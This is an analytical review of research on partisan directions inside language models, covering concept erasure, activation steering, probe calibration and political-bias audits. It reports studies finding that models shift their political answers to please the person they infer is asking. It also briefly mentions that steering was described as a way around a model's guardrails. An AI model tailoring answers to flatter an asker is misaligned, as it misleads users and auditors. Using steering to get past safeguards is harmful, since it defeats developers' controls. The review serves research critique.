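The example of heated tweets shows how this happens. Ablating the probe direction $(1, -1)$ turns $(s + n, n)$ into

$$\left(n + \tfrac{s}{2},\; n + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)$$

The original probe now gives every tweet a score of zero. But both numbers still contain information about ideology, and a new probe that adds them would have an AUC of about 0.64 if $n$ follows a bell curve.

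LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For two classes, let $a$ be the difference between their averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The method amounts to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot a}\,a, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}a$$

The method measures the concept with a probe, $w$, and then subtracts it along the mean difference, $a$. In the example, $w$ is proportional to $(1, -1)$ and $a$ to $(1, 0)$, so the result is $(n, n)$, with ideology removed and heat unchanged.

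Using AUC to check the erasure can mislead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't force every AUC to 0.5. Suppose every Democrat scores 0, while two-thirds of Republicans score −1 and the rest score 2. Both averages are 0, but a random Republican outscores a random Democrat a third of the time, so the AUC is about 0.33.

Different erasure methods can lead researchers to different conclusions about how a model uses the erased information. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, while 20 rounds of Elazar and colleagues' method deleted 360. Accuracy fell most at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE.

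LEACE also changes hidden states little enough that it can be applied at every layer, so later layers can't simply restore what it removed from an earlier one. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that changes hidden states more raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than guessing words from their frequency alone. Relying on that method would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

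Complete linear erasure removes more than ideology. It removes everything that helps a linear probe predict the label, so erasing party from tweets would also remove part of what the model represents about crime, voting rights and who controls the White House. Deleting the 20 leading political directions would also delete between 3.5% and 18.2% of the leading directions for unrelated concepts (sentiment or depression), according to measurements by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues. LEACE leaves behind information that only a non-linear probe could read, and later layers may be able to use it.

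Nobody seems to have applied LEACE to political directions yet. An obvious experiment would use it to erase party information from every layer of Llama 2 while the model writes speeches for Warren, Cruz and other senators, and would erase random directions as a control. Readers would then guess each speaker's party from the text, with names and states blacked out. If their accuracy fell to chance while the speeches stayed fluent, that would mean the model normally uses linear information about party, or something closely correlated with it, to write them.

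## Does the same direction govern other political tasks?

Pushing a model along the DW-NOMINATE direction changes its behaviour on other political tasks, but not always in the way we would expect from a general left–right axis. Zhang tested this in a 2025 paper, later expanded into the master's thesis with the congressional portraits. Zhang used the same method that Kim and colleagues had used to make essays more liberal or conservative, with probes trained on the same lawmakers. When pushed to the right, Llama 2 wrote more conservative text, but it also called more statements liberal and gave more votes to Joe Biden.

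### Judging which way a statement leans

For the first task, GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the voices of members of Congress. They covered abortion, the border wall, transgender bathroom access, military aid to Ukraine and Israel, and humanitarian aid to Gaza. Zhang asked Llama 2 chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative, while steering between 8 and 96 attention heads at seven strengths from −30 (left) to 30 (right). The table gives the correlation between the strength $\alpha$ and the average answer.

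| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about what the signs of its correlations mean. It codes "conservative" as −2 and "liberal" as 2, and reports that Llama 2 labeled most statements conservative when pushed left and liberal when pushed right. Under that coding, the correlation would be positive. But the table lists −0.97 for the same setting, and its caption says that a negative value means a leftward push produces more "conservative" answers. The simplest explanation is that the actual coding was reversed, though Zhang's thesis repeats the stated version. The caption is probably right, since it agrees with the plot of Llama 2's answers. Under either coding,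 Llama 3.1 mostly moves the opposite way from the other two models.

Each correlation is computed from only seven points, one for each strength, so it has to be above about 0.75 or below −0.75 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Ten of the fifteen pass, and within each model those that pass all have the same sign. The two correlations whose sign differs from the others for the same model, Llama 3.1 at 32 heads and Qwen at 16, both fall short. The sign changes within a model could therefore be noise, but the difference between Llama 3.1 and the other two models is harder to attribute to noise.

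The correlations also don't show how far the answers moved. If the average answer rose from 0 to 0.06 in equal steps, the correlation would be 1. If every answer flipped from one label to the other when $\alpha$ changed sign, and the answers averaged zero at $\alpha = 0$, it would be only 0.93. The two most extreme values of $\alpha$, −30 and 30, account for 64% of its squared variation, and Zhang left them out of the voting task because they often made the output incoherent.

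### One axis can produce both signs

Zhang compares Llama 2's behaviour to confirmation bias. On this account, the push moves the model's own position to the right, so more statements are to its left. Llama 3.1's opposite behaviour would mean it doesn't separate its own position from its perception of bias.

A single axis could produce both results. Suppose a model compares a statement's position $s$ with a reference point $m$, and answers "conservative" if $s$ is further right. A push of strength $\alpha$ may move both numbers, the first by $a\alpha$ and the second by $b\alpha$. The difference between them then becomes

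$$s - m + (a-b)\,\alpha$$

If a rightward push moves the reference point more than the statement, it produces more "liberal" answers, as in Llama 2. If it moves the statement more, the answers become more "conservative", as in Llama 3.1. Either result can then count as evidence for an ideological axis, unless the researcher predicts in advance which way the answers will shift.

Another possibility is that the push simply makes the word "liberal" or "conservative" more likely, whatever the statement. Asking which side each statement is biased *against* would test this. If a rightward push shifts Llama 2's assessment of the statements toward liberal, the model should answer "conservative" more often. If the push only favours the word "liberal", the model should still answer "liberal" more often, which would contradict its earlier answers.

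### Voting for Biden or Trump

In the second task, Zhang used 40 differently worded prompts that asked the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative and choose between Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang varied the push from −20 to 20 and applied it to 16, 32 or 64 heads.

The liberal persona chose Biden overwhelmingly in all three models, however hard Zhang pushed. The conservative persona was less stable. A rightward push made Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often, as expected, but it made Llama 2 choose Biden more often. Qwen's choices hardly changed. The thesis describes these results a little differently. It reports a modest rightward shift in Qwen as well as Llama 3.1, and "no clear directional shift" in Llama 2 despite the extra Biden votes.

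I don't think the liberal persona's stability needs an explanation in terms of ideology at all.

The prompt asks whom a liberal would vote for, and the correct answer is Biden regardless of the politics of the person answering. A fairer test would leave out the persona and ask the model to choose for a voter it knows nothing about.

The published averages could also hide a large effect. Suppose a model gives Biden a probability of 99.9%, which puts his logit about 6.9 above Trump's. A push that cuts this lead by 4 would still leave Biden at about 95%. The same push on a model that started at 50–50 would reduce Biden's probability to about 2%. Reporting the difference between the two logits would show whether the push had little effect on the liberal persona or had a large effect that Biden's initial lead concealed.

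### Rewriting a statement neutrally

The third task used only Llama 2. Zhang asked it to rewrite the 240 statements without political bias while steering 32 attention heads at a strength of −30, 0 or 30, and GPT-5 rated the rewrites on a left-right scale. The rewrites shifted in the direction of the steering despite the instruction to be neutral.

In the published example, the original statement calls for respecting privacy while making all students feel safe. Without a push, Llama 2 wrote about balancing privacy with an inclusive environment. When pushed left, it added a struggle against "systemic oppression and discrimination", and when pushed right, it stressed individuals' actions and preferences before becoming incoherent. Zhang sees an asymmetry, in which leftward pushes produce fluent progressive text and rightward pushes damage the output, but reports no measurements of fluency.

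Zhang had also planned to test whether small pushes could make rewrites more neutral by helping the model detect bias. The experiment can't test this because it compares only the two strongest pushes with no push. Rewriting is also similar to writing an essay, so it is the least surprising of the three tasks for the direction to carry over to.

### Why the tasks disagree

The effects of a rightward push, taken together, look like this:

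| Model | Labels for statements | Votes as a conservative | Neutral rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | More "liberal" | More for Biden | More conservative |
| Llama 3.1 | Mostly more "conservative" | More for Trump | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 | Mostly more "liberal" | Little change | Not tested |

Zhang's main explanation is that models represent political ideology in several partly separate subspaces, so the direction that governs how they talk about politics needn't govern how they vote. This is possible, but one direction's failure to change votes doesn't show that another direction would. Zhang would need to find one, for instance by training a probe on prompts about voters instead of lawmakers, and show that it changes votes without changing the labels for statements.

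The table doesn't fully fit with separate subspaces either. In both Llama models, labels and votes move together, towards "liberal" and Biden in Llama 2 and towards "conservative" and Trump in Llama 3.1. The exception is Llama 2's longer text, which moves in the opposite direction from its short answers. Perhaps the push affects a one-word answer differently from a paragraph, where each new word also builds on the ones before it.

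The differences between the models might also come from poorly estimated directions. They probably don't come from probes that predict badly, since Nourji's probes predicted lawmakers' scores well in all three models, and best in Llama 3.1. But these probes draw heavily on politicians' names, and a direction that predicts a senator's score well may still work poorly for changing votes.

Differences in strength are harder to rule out. Zhang used push strengths of up to 30 in the labelling task but only 20 in the voting task, so votes may have moved less partly because the pushes were weaker. Pushing more heads also adds to the total push, so the columns of the correlation table differ in total strength as well as in which heads they include.

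The same $\alpha$ also may not have the same effect in two models. The formula multiplies $\alpha$ by the standard deviation of a head's activations and by its probe weights. Suppose one model's activations are twice as large as another's but otherwise identical. The standard deviation doubles, but weights about half as large give the same predictions, so the push stays about the same size and is only half as strong relative to the activations. Scaling the weights to length 1 first would fix this, but Zhang doesn't mention doing so. Like the earlier steering experiments, this one doesn't include a comparison with random directions.

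Zhang's thesis adds that the persona in the prompt may already have pushed the model so far along the direction that steering has little further effect. It cites *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied directions for concepts such as factuality. That paper found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points. A direction learned from "In 2019, [name] said that" might therefore work differently after "as a conservative". Measuring the probe score before and after adding the persona would be a simple check.

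### Does training block conservative answers?

The remaining explanation is chat training, in which developers use human ratings to make models helpful and inoffensive. Zhang suggests that this training leaves models closer to mainstream liberal language than to strongly conservative language. Pushing the model to the right might then trigger a correction towards Biden. But Llama 3.1, also a chat model, moved towards Trump. Llama 2 also writes conservative essays when pushed, so any correction would have to be specific to questions like the one about voting. Repeating the experiment on the base model of Llama 2 would show whether the effect comes from chat training.

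Other work has found short political answers easier to shift. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including Llama 3.1, the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test is a questionnaire on economic and social views. They report that a simple intervention based on average activations reliably shifted answers towards other ideological positions in several languages. Apparently, then, training doesn't generally make political answers impossible to shift.

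In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) offer a different explanation for why some models resist. They define a model's "ideological depth" as both its ability to follow political instructions without failing and the richness of its internal political features. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Google's Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 two-choice political questions, using 874 to find steering directions and the other 126 for testing.

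They first told the models to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or with no persona, and gave them liberal arguments, conservative arguments or no arguments. Gemma nearly always answered, but Llama often declined to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues. Llama's answers were missing about 22% of the time on LGBTQ rights and 16% on traditional values and gender roles, but no more than 6% on the other topics shown.

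They then pushed both models towards conservative answers, once with a mean-difference direction and once with selected sparse autoencoder features. Gemma's answers became steadily more conservative, and none were missing. The main effect in Llama was more missing answers, which averaged between 5.5% and 10.5% depending on the method and whether the prompt included an argument.

To explain the difference, Kabir and colleagues counted autoencoder features. The 126 test questions activated 18,458 different features in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama, and a typical question activated 7.3 times as many in Gemma as in Llama. They conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the political concepts it would need, not because of safety training.

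The 7.3 figure is weak support for this. Kabir and colleagues describe it as a count of political features, but it includes every feature that responded to a question, whether to its politics, grammar or layout. When they counted only features that were more active on one side's answers than on the other's, Gemma had about twice as many as Llama (334 against 167 by strength of activity, and 368 against 157 by frequency). Even that gap may partly reflect the autoencoders. Both have about 131,000 features, but how many are active at once depends on how the designers trained them, as with Tam's limit of 64. The Llama autoencoder was also trained on the base model, while Kabir and colleagues tested the instruct model.

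They also had GPT-4o-mini guess each question's topic from descriptions of its active features. With Gemma's features, 149 of 212 guesses were correct. With Llama's, GPT-4o-mini usually couldn't choose a topic, and only 13 of its 20 guesses were correct. This suggests that Gemma's features have more informative descriptions. But recognising that a question is about abortion doesn't require representing the liberal and conservative positions on it.

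In the most direct test, an ablation, Kabir and colleagues set 71 of Gemma's politically relevant features to zero. This caused the model to refuse or fail to answer on most topics, up to about 17% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the failures may come from a general loss of ability, and they report no comparison with 71 equally active features unrelated to politics. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether losing political concepts has a larger effect than losing others.

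Even a clear result in Gemma wouldn't explain why Llama refuses. Llama's refusals cluster on LGBTQ rights and gender roles, where one would expect safety training to restrict answers most, and it seldom refuses on healthcare or welfare. Llama 3.1 also doesn't seem to lack conservative concepts. Its probe performed best of the three in Nourji's comparison. It produced more votes for Trump when Zhang steered it to the right, and when Tam did the same, its output described Medicare for All as a nightmare for taxpayers. Safety training seems the more likely cause of most of its refusals.

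### From text to pictures

Zhang's thesis applies the direction to images. Qwen3-VL cuts a picture into patches and converts each into a token that passes through the same layers as text. Zhang computed a probe score for every patch and laid the scores over the picture as a heatmap. After the congressional portraits and Twitter images, Zhang applied this method to 25,000 general photographs from Unsplash, a stock photo site.

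Photographs of crowded cities, diverse groups of people, environmental protests, Pride symbols and public transport scored as liberal, while those of open countryside, cattle, cowboys and petrol stations scored as conservative. Zhang calls this exploratory because the photographs have no political labels, and doesn't report how often the pattern holds.

Zhang takes the direction's transfer to so many settings as further support for a shared representation of identity, party and ideology. But, as with the news outlets, a direction for "associated with Republicans" would transfer just as well. A picture of a herd of cattle contains nothing about taxes or abortion, though cattle are associated with rural areas, where Americans tend to vote Republican. A harder test would use pictures in which the setting and the message conflict, such as a farmer holding a sign in favour of abortion rights.

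Zhang also steered Janus-Pro, a model that generates both text and images. It generates an image as a sequence of codes, predicting each from the ones before, so the same formula can be applied to its attention heads during generation. For the prompt "A politician", steering left produced softer, more relaxed faces, and steering right produced stiffer postures and sterner expressions. For "Hillary Clinton", at strengths of −100 and 100, the left image showed her standing under spotlights among a crowd, in a high-collared Zhongshan suit, the style associated with Mao. The right image showed her in a black leather jacket in a much darker scene.

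These pictures show that a direction learned from text can affect image generation, but it's hard to say what the direction represents there. Zhang shows only a few examples, without ratings or a comparison with pushes in random directions. The Clinton pictures also go far beyond the scale used to train the probe. That scale comes from votes in the 2019–21 Congress, which had no member with politics like Mao's, so a push this strong probably reflects whatever the model associates with the far left and far right.

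## Does a probe score reveal the model's own political leaning?

A probe score on its own doesn't reveal a model's political leaning. To read it that way, a researcher would need to know whose politics the score reflects and which score is neutral, and no political probing study has established both. For example, in *The Neutral Mask*, Tam's second paper on Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the instruct model's scores were on the Republican side, yet its answers were balanced. Questionnaires, meanwhile, usually place chat models on the left.

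### Whose politics?

A hidden state can score as conservative because the model favours conservative positions by default, which would be a leaning of its own. It can also score that way for at least three other reasons: the text may be conservative, the model may be writing in a conservative's voice, or the user may seem to be a conservative.

Suppose three writers use the sentence "Medicare for All would be a disaster."

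| What comes next | Wording of the sentence | Writer's position |
|---|---|---|
| That was the senator's view. | Right | Unknown |
| I agree with every word. | Right | Right |
| That is plainly false. | Right | Left |

The probe score at the full stop after "disaster" is the same in all three texts because the model's attention at that point covers only the text so far, not the next sentence. The scores may differ by the end of each text, but a high score for the second text could reflect the attack on Medicare for All, the writer's agreement with that attack, or the model's guess that the user who pasted in the text is a Republican. If the model had written the text as a Republican's speech, the score would reflect the role it was playing.

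Tweets from Congress are poor training data for telling these cases apart. Members mostly tweet their own views in their own words, so a tweet's wording and its author's position nearly always match, and a probe can rely on either. Testing Tam's probe on a few hundred texts like those in the table would show which one it relies on.

Language models can apparently represent several distinct viewpoints. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), linear probes decode what a story's protagonist believes separately from what an all-knowing observer would believe.

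Assigning the model a role can greatly change a probe's score. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial examples, such as true and false statements about films, without giving the model a role. Then they told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to contested statements. The statements were the same in each condition, so any change in the scores must come from the role. For factual claims that they expected liberals to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no role, 98% in the liberal role, and well below 50% in the conservative role. For contested actions that they expected conservatives to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% in the liberal role and 67% to 97% in the conservative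 role, depending on the type of probe.

A model may also represent the user's politics. According to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), two models could identify people's political alignment even from posts that weren't explicitly political. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed their views over several turns and then asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the users' statements as signs of a political identity, not only as opinions on the issue at hand. A probe applied to such a conversation could easily detect the user's politics. A probing study could borrow the design of *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which varies the user's identity, the user's stated opinion and the model's assigned role separately.

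### Balanced answers, Republican scores

Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some were about contested issues, and others were about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. Tam projected each sentence's layer-18 hidden state onto the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets.

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Average | Standard deviation |
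|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 84 prompts | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Instruct model, 84 prompts | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |
| Democratic tweets | – | – | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets | – | – | 0.080 | 0.097 |

The base model's scores span 1.753 and the instruct model's about 0.4. The base model scored highest when it completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, and lowest when it completed "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of that civil liberties group. The instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their aims. On abortion, it called the topic complex and began to set out the arguments. Tam describes all 84 of the instruct model's answers as neutral, but reports no rating procedure.

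The extreme base scores probably reflect what the prompts are about. A sentence about the Heritage Foundation could score as Republican in any model that associates the organisation with Republicans, whatever that model's own leaning.

The probe's scale also doesn't carry over from tweets to unfinished sentences. The Heritage Foundation prompt scores about 12 standard deviations above the average tweet by a Republican member of Congress. If the Republican tweets' scores follow a bell curve, the instruct model's average of 0.169 is higher than about 82% of them, even though the model lists arguments on both sides and gives general tips on steak.

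### Where the 0.169 comes from

To explain the offset, Tam used a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets to split the score into three parts:

$$h \cdot \hat w = b \cdot \hat w + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat w) + \varepsilon \cdot \hat w$$

Here $b$ is the autoencoder's constant, $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $\varepsilon$ whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

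| Part | Average contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |

The average score of the congressional tweets must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, whatever the mix of parties. The constant is higher than that, so it can't be the average tweet's position on the partisan axis, although Tam interprets it as the place where the tweets fall. The autoencoder learns its constant and features together, and on the tweets the other two parts must lower the score by at least 0.034 on average. Another autoencoder could rebuild the same hidden states with a different constant, so the 68% depends partly on this particular autoencoder. Tam's main point still holds that the constant can't be a reaction to the 84 prompts, because training on the tweets fixed it before the model processed any of them.

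The features' net contribution of 0.041 is a small difference between two larger sums. On an average prompt, about 34 features push the score right by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push it left by 0.191. Feature 32143 contributes roughly 0.03, which is 79% of the net contribution but only about 14% of the rightward push.

This feature responds to formal prose with numbered items and cited statistics. The 20 tweets that activate it most cover subjects as varied as election reform, Hamas and fentanyl, and 18 of them came from Republicans. Tam concludes that chat training taught the model a formal, structured style, which counts as slightly Republican only because Republicans used it more in these tweets. That is plausible, though 20 tweets are weak evidence for why the style counts as Republican.

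The size of the feature's effect is uncertain because two of Tam's figures for it are inconsistent. The text gives the feature's alignment with the probe direction, $d_i \cdot \hat w$, as 0.027. In the steering experiment, adding 6 units of the feature raises the score by 0.44, which implies an alignment of about 0.073. At its average strength of 1.2, the feature would then contribute 0.088 to the score instead of 0.032, which is more than all the features combined are supposed to contribute.

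Part of the explanation may be that Tam didn't use the same scale throughout. Adding six units of the full probe direction raises the score by 12, but would raise it by 6 if the direction had length 1. If Tam scaled the direction to length 1 before adding it, the weights used for scoring must have length 2. Halving 0.073 gives 0.037, which is closer to 0.027 but still doesn't match. The sign is the same either way, so the feature pushes towards the Republican side, but it could account for between a fifth and half of the 0.169.

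### Did chat training cut the link?

Tam concludes that further training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the output. The evidence includes five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration, which were occasionally active in the base model but zero on all 84 prompts in the instruct model.

But this autoencoder allows only 64 active features, so a political feature that ranked 65th in strength would count as inactive. The instruct model also reused a small set of features across the prompts (244 in total, compared with 706 in the base model), and features for its answering style could have kept political features out of the top 64.

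The other evidence comes from a steering experiment in which Tam pushed both models along five features and the full probe direction while they completed 12 prompts. At a steering strength of 6 on the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still described what the programmes are designed to do. The partisan score shifted by the same amount in both models. Tam takes this as a sign that steering still changes the instruct model's representation, but that the representation no longer affects its text.

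But pushing the activations along the probe's direction shifts the score by simple arithmetic, as Tam partly acknowledges, and would shift the score of a list of random numbers by the same amount. The equal shift is therefore not evidence that partisan structure survived the training.

The difference in the text is evidence about the features more than about the partisan direction. A push along the Biden feature moves the partisan score by 1.46, an eighth as far as an equally strong push along the full partisan direction. The two directions are close to perpendicular, so most of each feature push was in directions other than the partisan one. Tam includes the full direction as a control but doesn't show the text it produced.

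In the earlier paper, Tam pushed the instruct model along the full direction at layer 18, and its text changed from praising Medicare for All to attacking it. Tam describes this result as a way around the model's guardrails, but the push couldn't have changed the text if training had cut the path it used, as training supposedly had. The two papers are easier to reconcile if chat training made the output less sensitive to political pushes without disconnecting it. Comparing the strengths of the pushes would help, but one paper gives them in fixed units and the other as a share of the hidden state's length.

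### A borrowed probe and a changed prompt

The instruct model's narrower range of scores doesn't show that training compressed the partisan signal. Tam fitted the direction only to the instruct model and warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. That warning also applies to comparing the two models' ranges.

In the earlier example of heated tweets, the probe $(1, -1)$ read ideology, $s$, from the hidden state $(s + n,\; n)$ by cancelling the heat, $n$. Suppose that hidden state comes from the instruct model, and the base model stores the same information as $(s + 2n,\; n)$. Applied to the base model, the instruct model's probe returns $s + n$. With the earlier variances of 1 for $s$ and 4 for $n$, the base model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.24, compared with 1 for the instruct model. Using the borrowed probe would therefore make it look as if training had compressed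 partisanship, even though it is equally strong in both models. A probe fitted to the base model would be $(1, -2)$ and return $s$ exactly.

Whether a direction survives chat training depends on the concept. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two versions of Llama. At telling true statements from false ones, a probe from the base model always scored within four percentage points of the instruct model's own probe. The refusal direction transferred poorly. Adding the base model's direction made the instruct model refuse only 8% of the harmless requests in the test, while adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of them. Partisanship might behave like truth, since models presumably learn about the parties before chat training, but Tam would need to fit a probe to the base model to find out.

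The base and instruct models may also have received different prompts. In Tam's earlier paper, the instruct model continued the unfinished sentences. In *The Neutral Mask* it starts a new sentence, such as "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", as a chat model does when it receives a sentence as a user's message. Chat software normally wraps such a message in fixed markers, the last of which opens the model's turn. If Tam recorded the hidden state there, all 84 instruct prompts ended in the same token, while the base prompts ended in different words, such as "promotes" and "was". That alone could narrow the range of scores and make the same features appear repeatedly, and it could also explain some of the neutral text. Tam doesn't say which token the scores come from or whether the prompts included such markers. Running both models on identical text would remove this doubt.

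### Why zero isn't neutral

For Tam's tweets, the probe's dividing line between the parties is probably close to zero, because the two party averages are almost equally far from zero. But the line's position depends on the training data. If each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, doubling the number of Democratic tweets would move the line right by about 0.03, nearly a fifth of the gap between the parties, without any change in the model.

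A different kind of text can shift every score at once. If unfinished sentences differ from tweets by some constant $c$ in the hidden state, then

$$w \cdot (h + c) = w \cdot h + w \cdot c$$

and all their scores move by $w \cdot c$, whatever the sentences are about. A shift of 0.17 would put nearly everything on the Republican side, much as a misplaced threshold could make a model answer "left" for almost every tweet in MITweet. The base model's average, 0.101, is also above that of Republican tweets. This fits a difference between tweets and prompts, though the borrowed probe makes that figure hard to interpret.

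Safety probes have the same problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones. On a new set of prompts, the default threshold would have blocked roughly a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new one. The probes still ranked the new prompts better than chance, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84. So a probe's zero point can become useless on new texts even when the probe keeps much of its ability to rank them.

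Even for tweets, zero is only the midpoint between two parties in one period. A tweet could score zero because it has no partisan content, such as one about a new veterans' clinic, or because it attacks both parties. If Republicans started to write more like Democrats, the midpoint would move even if no policy had changed.

### A separate scale for each topic and language

One remedy is to build the scale from texts that match the ones under test. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clash of Languages* for 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, they asked the model for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They trained a logistic probe on the 20 one-sided passages and used it to place the neutral ones on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (for). However, the probe's inputs come from separate embedding models, which turn a finished text into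 a list of numbers, and not from the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. The probes therefore measure what the models wrote and can't reveal a leaning that doesn't show in the text.

The language of the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. Differences in wording between prompts with the same model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Of the rest, language and its interactions with topic made up 62%, and everything involving the model made up 12%. No language was consistently more favourable than another. Chinese and Portuguese scores were far apart on public transport, in the same direction for all 11 models, but the gap narrowed or reversed on most other topics.

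With only one wording per sentence and one language, Tam's 84 prompts can't show how much the scores depend on either.

Translation may explain some of the language effect, since one language model produced the translated phrases that every model received. Amayuelas and colleagues estimate that swapping a phrase for a near-synonym moved the scores of neutral passages by 0.163, while changing the language moved them by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. A different translation would have to matter considerably more than a synonym to explain the whole effect. Human raters agreed only moderately with the probe on single passages, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two English raters. They agreed with it more closely on topic averages.

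A probe score of zero isn't neutral either. Suppose a model argues for a policy at full strength, scoring 3 on an ideal scale, but hedges when it argues against the policy and reaches only −1. The probe's zero then sits at the midpoint, which is 1 on the ideal scale, so a balanced passage at 0 falls on the "against" side. This is a realistic worry because an AI judge found more hedging in the passages against than in those in favour. Some of the opposing passages must also be rather artificial, since the prompts on public transport ask for texts for and against "urban mobility", which is an odd thing to oppose.

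Amayuelas and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by making only relative claims. They rescale the scores around an average before comparing languages, so a positive score means more favourable than usual for that topic, not favourable in absolute terms. Being "for" something also has no fixed political side, since supporting environmental policies is usually left-wing in America but supporting "defense operations" may well not be. The study is good evidence that a model's supposedly neutral text shifts with the prompt, but it doesn't show whether any model leans left or right.

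### Do questionnaires do better?

Unlike probes, questionnaires contain direct questions about political positions, and chat models' answers usually place them on the left. Tam suggests that the format may be responsible, since a model that must agree or disagree can't present both sides. But a model that writes a balanced essay may still have a political leaning.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight small and medium-sized open-weight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model was asked to reason in free text before answering all significantly affected the result.

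The test's zero point is also hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the scoring and found that random answers average out at the exact centre. Some of the smallest models scored near the centre, possibly because their answers had little to do with the questions.

The apparent identity of the person asking can matter even more than the format. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 of the most partisan questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They varied only a short introduction and counted how often a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

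| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the left-wing answers language models usually give are partly an attempt to please the person asking. When asked who was probably behind the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

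A model might instead take "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas they would expect strongly left-wing models to resist more if they were merely following instructions. But the correlation doesn't rule out instruction-following. If all six models played a conservative equally well, they would all end up in the same place, so the ones that started furthest left would move the most.

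The researchers' follow-up also suggests that the models' left-wing default has little to do with assuming the asker is an academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as a retiree filling in a survey moved the answers right by 0.03 on the study's distance measure, and "an ordinary American" had about the same effect. Introducing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them right by 0.47. So the models lean left for most ordinary askers, but the lean is easy to reverse.

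Kozlowski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam studied, with no role. Their truth and morality probes classified most of the liberal stances as true or acceptable, and the model's written responses tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. But when they placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis inside the model, a word's position on one axis was practically unrelated to its position on the other (correlation 0.02). The same model therefore looks Republican on Tam's probe, liberal on contested claims, and neutral in its associations between words.

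The judgements of contested claims come closest to what people usually mean by a political leaning. The factual claims are weaker evidence than the moral ones because they cover subjects such as climate change and election fraud, where a model may agree with liberals simply because the evidence supports their position. In the role experiment, a one-sentence instruction reversed many of the judgements, so even these hold only for the default assistant.
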